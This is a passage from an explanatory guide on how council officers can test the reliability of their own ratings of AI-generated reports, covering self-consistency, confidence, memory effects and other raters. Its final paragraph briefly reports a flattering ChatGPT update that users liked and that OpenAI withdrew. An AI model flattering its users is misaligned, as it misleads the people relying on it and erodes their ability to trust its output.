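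The manager repeated only five of the eight uncertain choices, when tossing a coin would repeat about four. The confident choices are much more stable. If the council has to rely on an uncertain choice, it should ask someone else to read both reports.

But 20 pairs are too few to be sure that the manager's confidence is informative. If the four reversals had nothing to do with confidence, three or more of them would still fall among the eight uncertain choices about 15% of the time. Several officers could pool their results to test whether confidence predicts repeated choices across the group, but testing this for one person would take many more pairs.

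### Being consistently wrong

Suppose experts compare the 12 pairs the manager was confident about and agree with seven of the manager's choices. The manager expected to repeat 90% of these choices and did repeat 92%. If the manager was also 90% sure of being right, that confidence was 32 points higher than the experts' 58% agreement.

The manager reversed only one of the 12 choices, so at least four of the five that the experts rejected were ones the manager made both times. Perhaps the manager is impressed by a long list of topics and never checks the figures, a habit that would be just as strong two weeks later. A fixed bias can make someone more consistent, so self-consistency is least useful for detecting the errors that a person makes every time.

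Whether the manager should defer to the experts depends on the question. If it is which report has fewer factual errors, and the experts can point to the errors, the manager should defer. But the experts have no special authority on which report the manager finds easier to use, and the manager's own repeated choices are probably the best evidence of that. Choosing a report for councillors involves both kinds of question, so it helps to ask about accuracy and usefulness separately.

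Confidence can cause consistency as well as predict it. *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias* describes an experiment that raised people's confidence in a perceptual task without making them more accurate. People whose confidence rose more changed their minds less, with a correlation of −0.69. A persuasive report might similarly make an officer surer of a judgement, and less willing to revise it, without making the judgement better.

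*When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) provides broader evidence that confidence can mislead. It brings together 16 experiments in which people answered two-choice questions and rated their confidence. The questions covered general knowledge, geography, memory, line lengths and other people's opinions.

When most people got a question right, those who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't, but on questions that tended to mislead people, those who answered wrongly were more confident. For example, many people wrongly think Minneapolis is south of Hamilton, Ontario, because they know the United States is mostly south of Canada. All 16 experiments showed this reversal, although several included misleading questions on purpose.

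In Koriat's explanation, people bring to mind several considerations and feel confident when most of them support the same answer. Different people think of much the same considerations, so the common answer tends to feel right whether or not it is. Confidence usually indicates accuracy because the common answer is usually correct.

His questions had right answers, so his experiments didn't directly test ratings of quality, but a similar effect is plausible for AI reports. If a wrong winter range looks reasonable to almost everyone, the officers who accept it may be more confident than the one who questions it. They may also accept it again two weeks later, because they will think of the same considerations.

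Self-consistency is still useful because it limits how accurate someone can be. If one report in a pair is really better and an officer chooses each report once, one of the two choices must be wrong. Over both rounds, this gives:

- highest possible accuracy = 1 − (share of pairs reversed ÷ 2)

The manager reversed three of the eight uncertain choices, so at most 81% of those judgements can have been right. For the confident choices, the limit is 96%. The experts' 58% shows that real accuracy can be far below the limit.

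The formula can reveal overconfidence without an answer key, even in someone like the finance officer, whose confidence never varies. Suppose the officer is 85% sure of every choice but reverses eight of the 20 pairs. Across the two rounds, at most 32 of the 40 choices can be right, or 80%, so the officer's confidence was at least five points too high for these pairs. Bad luck could explain such a small gap, but a larger gap over more pairs would be a clear warning.

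This test can reveal mistakes but can't confirm accuracy, because an officer who never reverses a choice could be right every time or wrong every time. The calculation also assumes that one report in each pair is better. If two reports are equally good, choosing each of them once isn't a mistake, so officers should be able to record a tie.

### Memory and real changes of mind

An officer who remembers giving Report B an 8 may give it another 8 to appear consistent. Repeat ratings would then measure memory as well as judgement.

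Two studies of food choices guarded against this. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice*, 33 people rated the same foods twice without knowing there would be a second round, so they had no reason to memorise where they had put the slider. The instructions in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making* told people to go by their current opinion when they chose between foods and not to try to remember their earlier ratings.

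The council can use both methods, but it can surprise officers with repeats only once. After that, mixing old pairs with new ones makes it harder for officers to tell which judgements will count as repeats. Changing the labels and order stops officers from relying on "the first one" or "System X", but they may still recognise a report by an unusual recommendation. Voigt and colleagues' results suggest that having chosen a report once could change how officers value it, even if they have forgotten it.

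A longer gap between rounds reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their minds for good reasons. Cash and Oppenheimer kept the gap to one or two days partly because preferences might change over a longer period. They also wanted to avoid losing participants, since less consistent people are more likely to drop out, which would make the remaining group look too reliable. Two weeks seems a sensible compromise for reports, but no experiment has established the best interval.

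People sometimes reverse a preference because they have learned something. Suppose the manager first prefers Report B, then hears how much a neighbouring council paid for its grid connection, and now prefers Report A because it covers connection costs. The manager's judgement has improved, but the repeat rate falls. Shankar and colleagues saw people revise their criteria as they graded more outputs, so some change is likely even without new information from elsewhere.

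Other reversals mean only that the person never had a strong preference. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) examined experiments in which researchers secretly swap what a person chose for the option they rejected. People often fail to mention the swap, which can make them seem unaware of their own preferences. In this study, people who had been confident in their choice were more likely to report a swap. Comments from some of the others suggested they had been indifferent and were happy to accept the alternative.

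When an officer reverses a choice, the council can ask whether the officer learned something, changed priorities or found the choice close from the start. Officers should answer before they see how their reversals affect their results, because saying they learned something makes them look better. A third round can also help, because the manager should choose Report A again if the change of mind was real, whereas someone with no preference would do so only about half the time.

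### Comparing with other people's ratings

Other people's ratings can reveal mistakes that self-consistency misses, because another reader may not share the first rater's blind spots. If the transport manager twice gives Report A 8 out of 10 and an engineer gives it 3, the disagreement gives them a reason to discuss their scores, though the scores alone don't show who is right. The engineer can then point to the winter range.

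Comparing a person's ratings with other people's can also show that the person is unusually strict or generous. A manager whose scores are always two points above everyone else's could still rank the reports well, so a difference in strictness doesn't by itself show poor judgement.

A second opinion can matter even among experts. In GDPval, some of the experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses preferred its work. An expert who had been 95% sure of the original verdict could learn from that disagreement, although the new expert might have been wrong.

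Agreement is weaker evidence when people share a misconception, and Koriat's results suggest that people could also be highly confident in a common mistake. One person who has checked the bus maker's test data adds much more evidence than another councillor who accepts the winter range without checking it.

*Herding*, in which people copy earlier ratings, also makes agreement misleading. An officer whose score matched an average of copied ratings could become more confident for no good reason.

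The officer should therefore record a score and a level of confidence before seeing anyone else's. The officer can revise them afterwards, but the council should keep both versions. The first shows how well the officer judges alone, and the second shows whether the officer makes good use of other opinions.

People also need different things from a report, and an average rating hides those differences. It is more helpful to show each rating with the person's role, what they used the report for and a sentence explaining the score. A councillor could then compare their judgement with the judgements of people who used the report for a similar purpose. Even then, people who volunteer a rating may differ from those who don't.

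Other people's preferences can also be used to check how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy in predicting those preferences. Before the councillors vote on two reports, an officer could predict which one most of them will prefer and say how likely the prediction is to be right. The vote then shows whether the prediction was right. After enough predictions, the officer can check whether those made with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time.

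In one of Koriat's experiments, which used a similar task, 41 people predicted what most others would prefer on 60 questions. Most predictions were right on 49 questions and wrong on 10. People who made the majority prediction were more confident than those who didn't, even when the majority was wrong. The officers should therefore include reports where the councillors' preferences are likely to surprise them.

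Officers learn from this exercise to predict what readers like, which is useful for judging clarity or ease of use. They can't learn from it whether the readers are right. ChatGPT's users seemed to like the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew, and a councillor may prefer a report with the wrong winter range because that range makes the decision easier.
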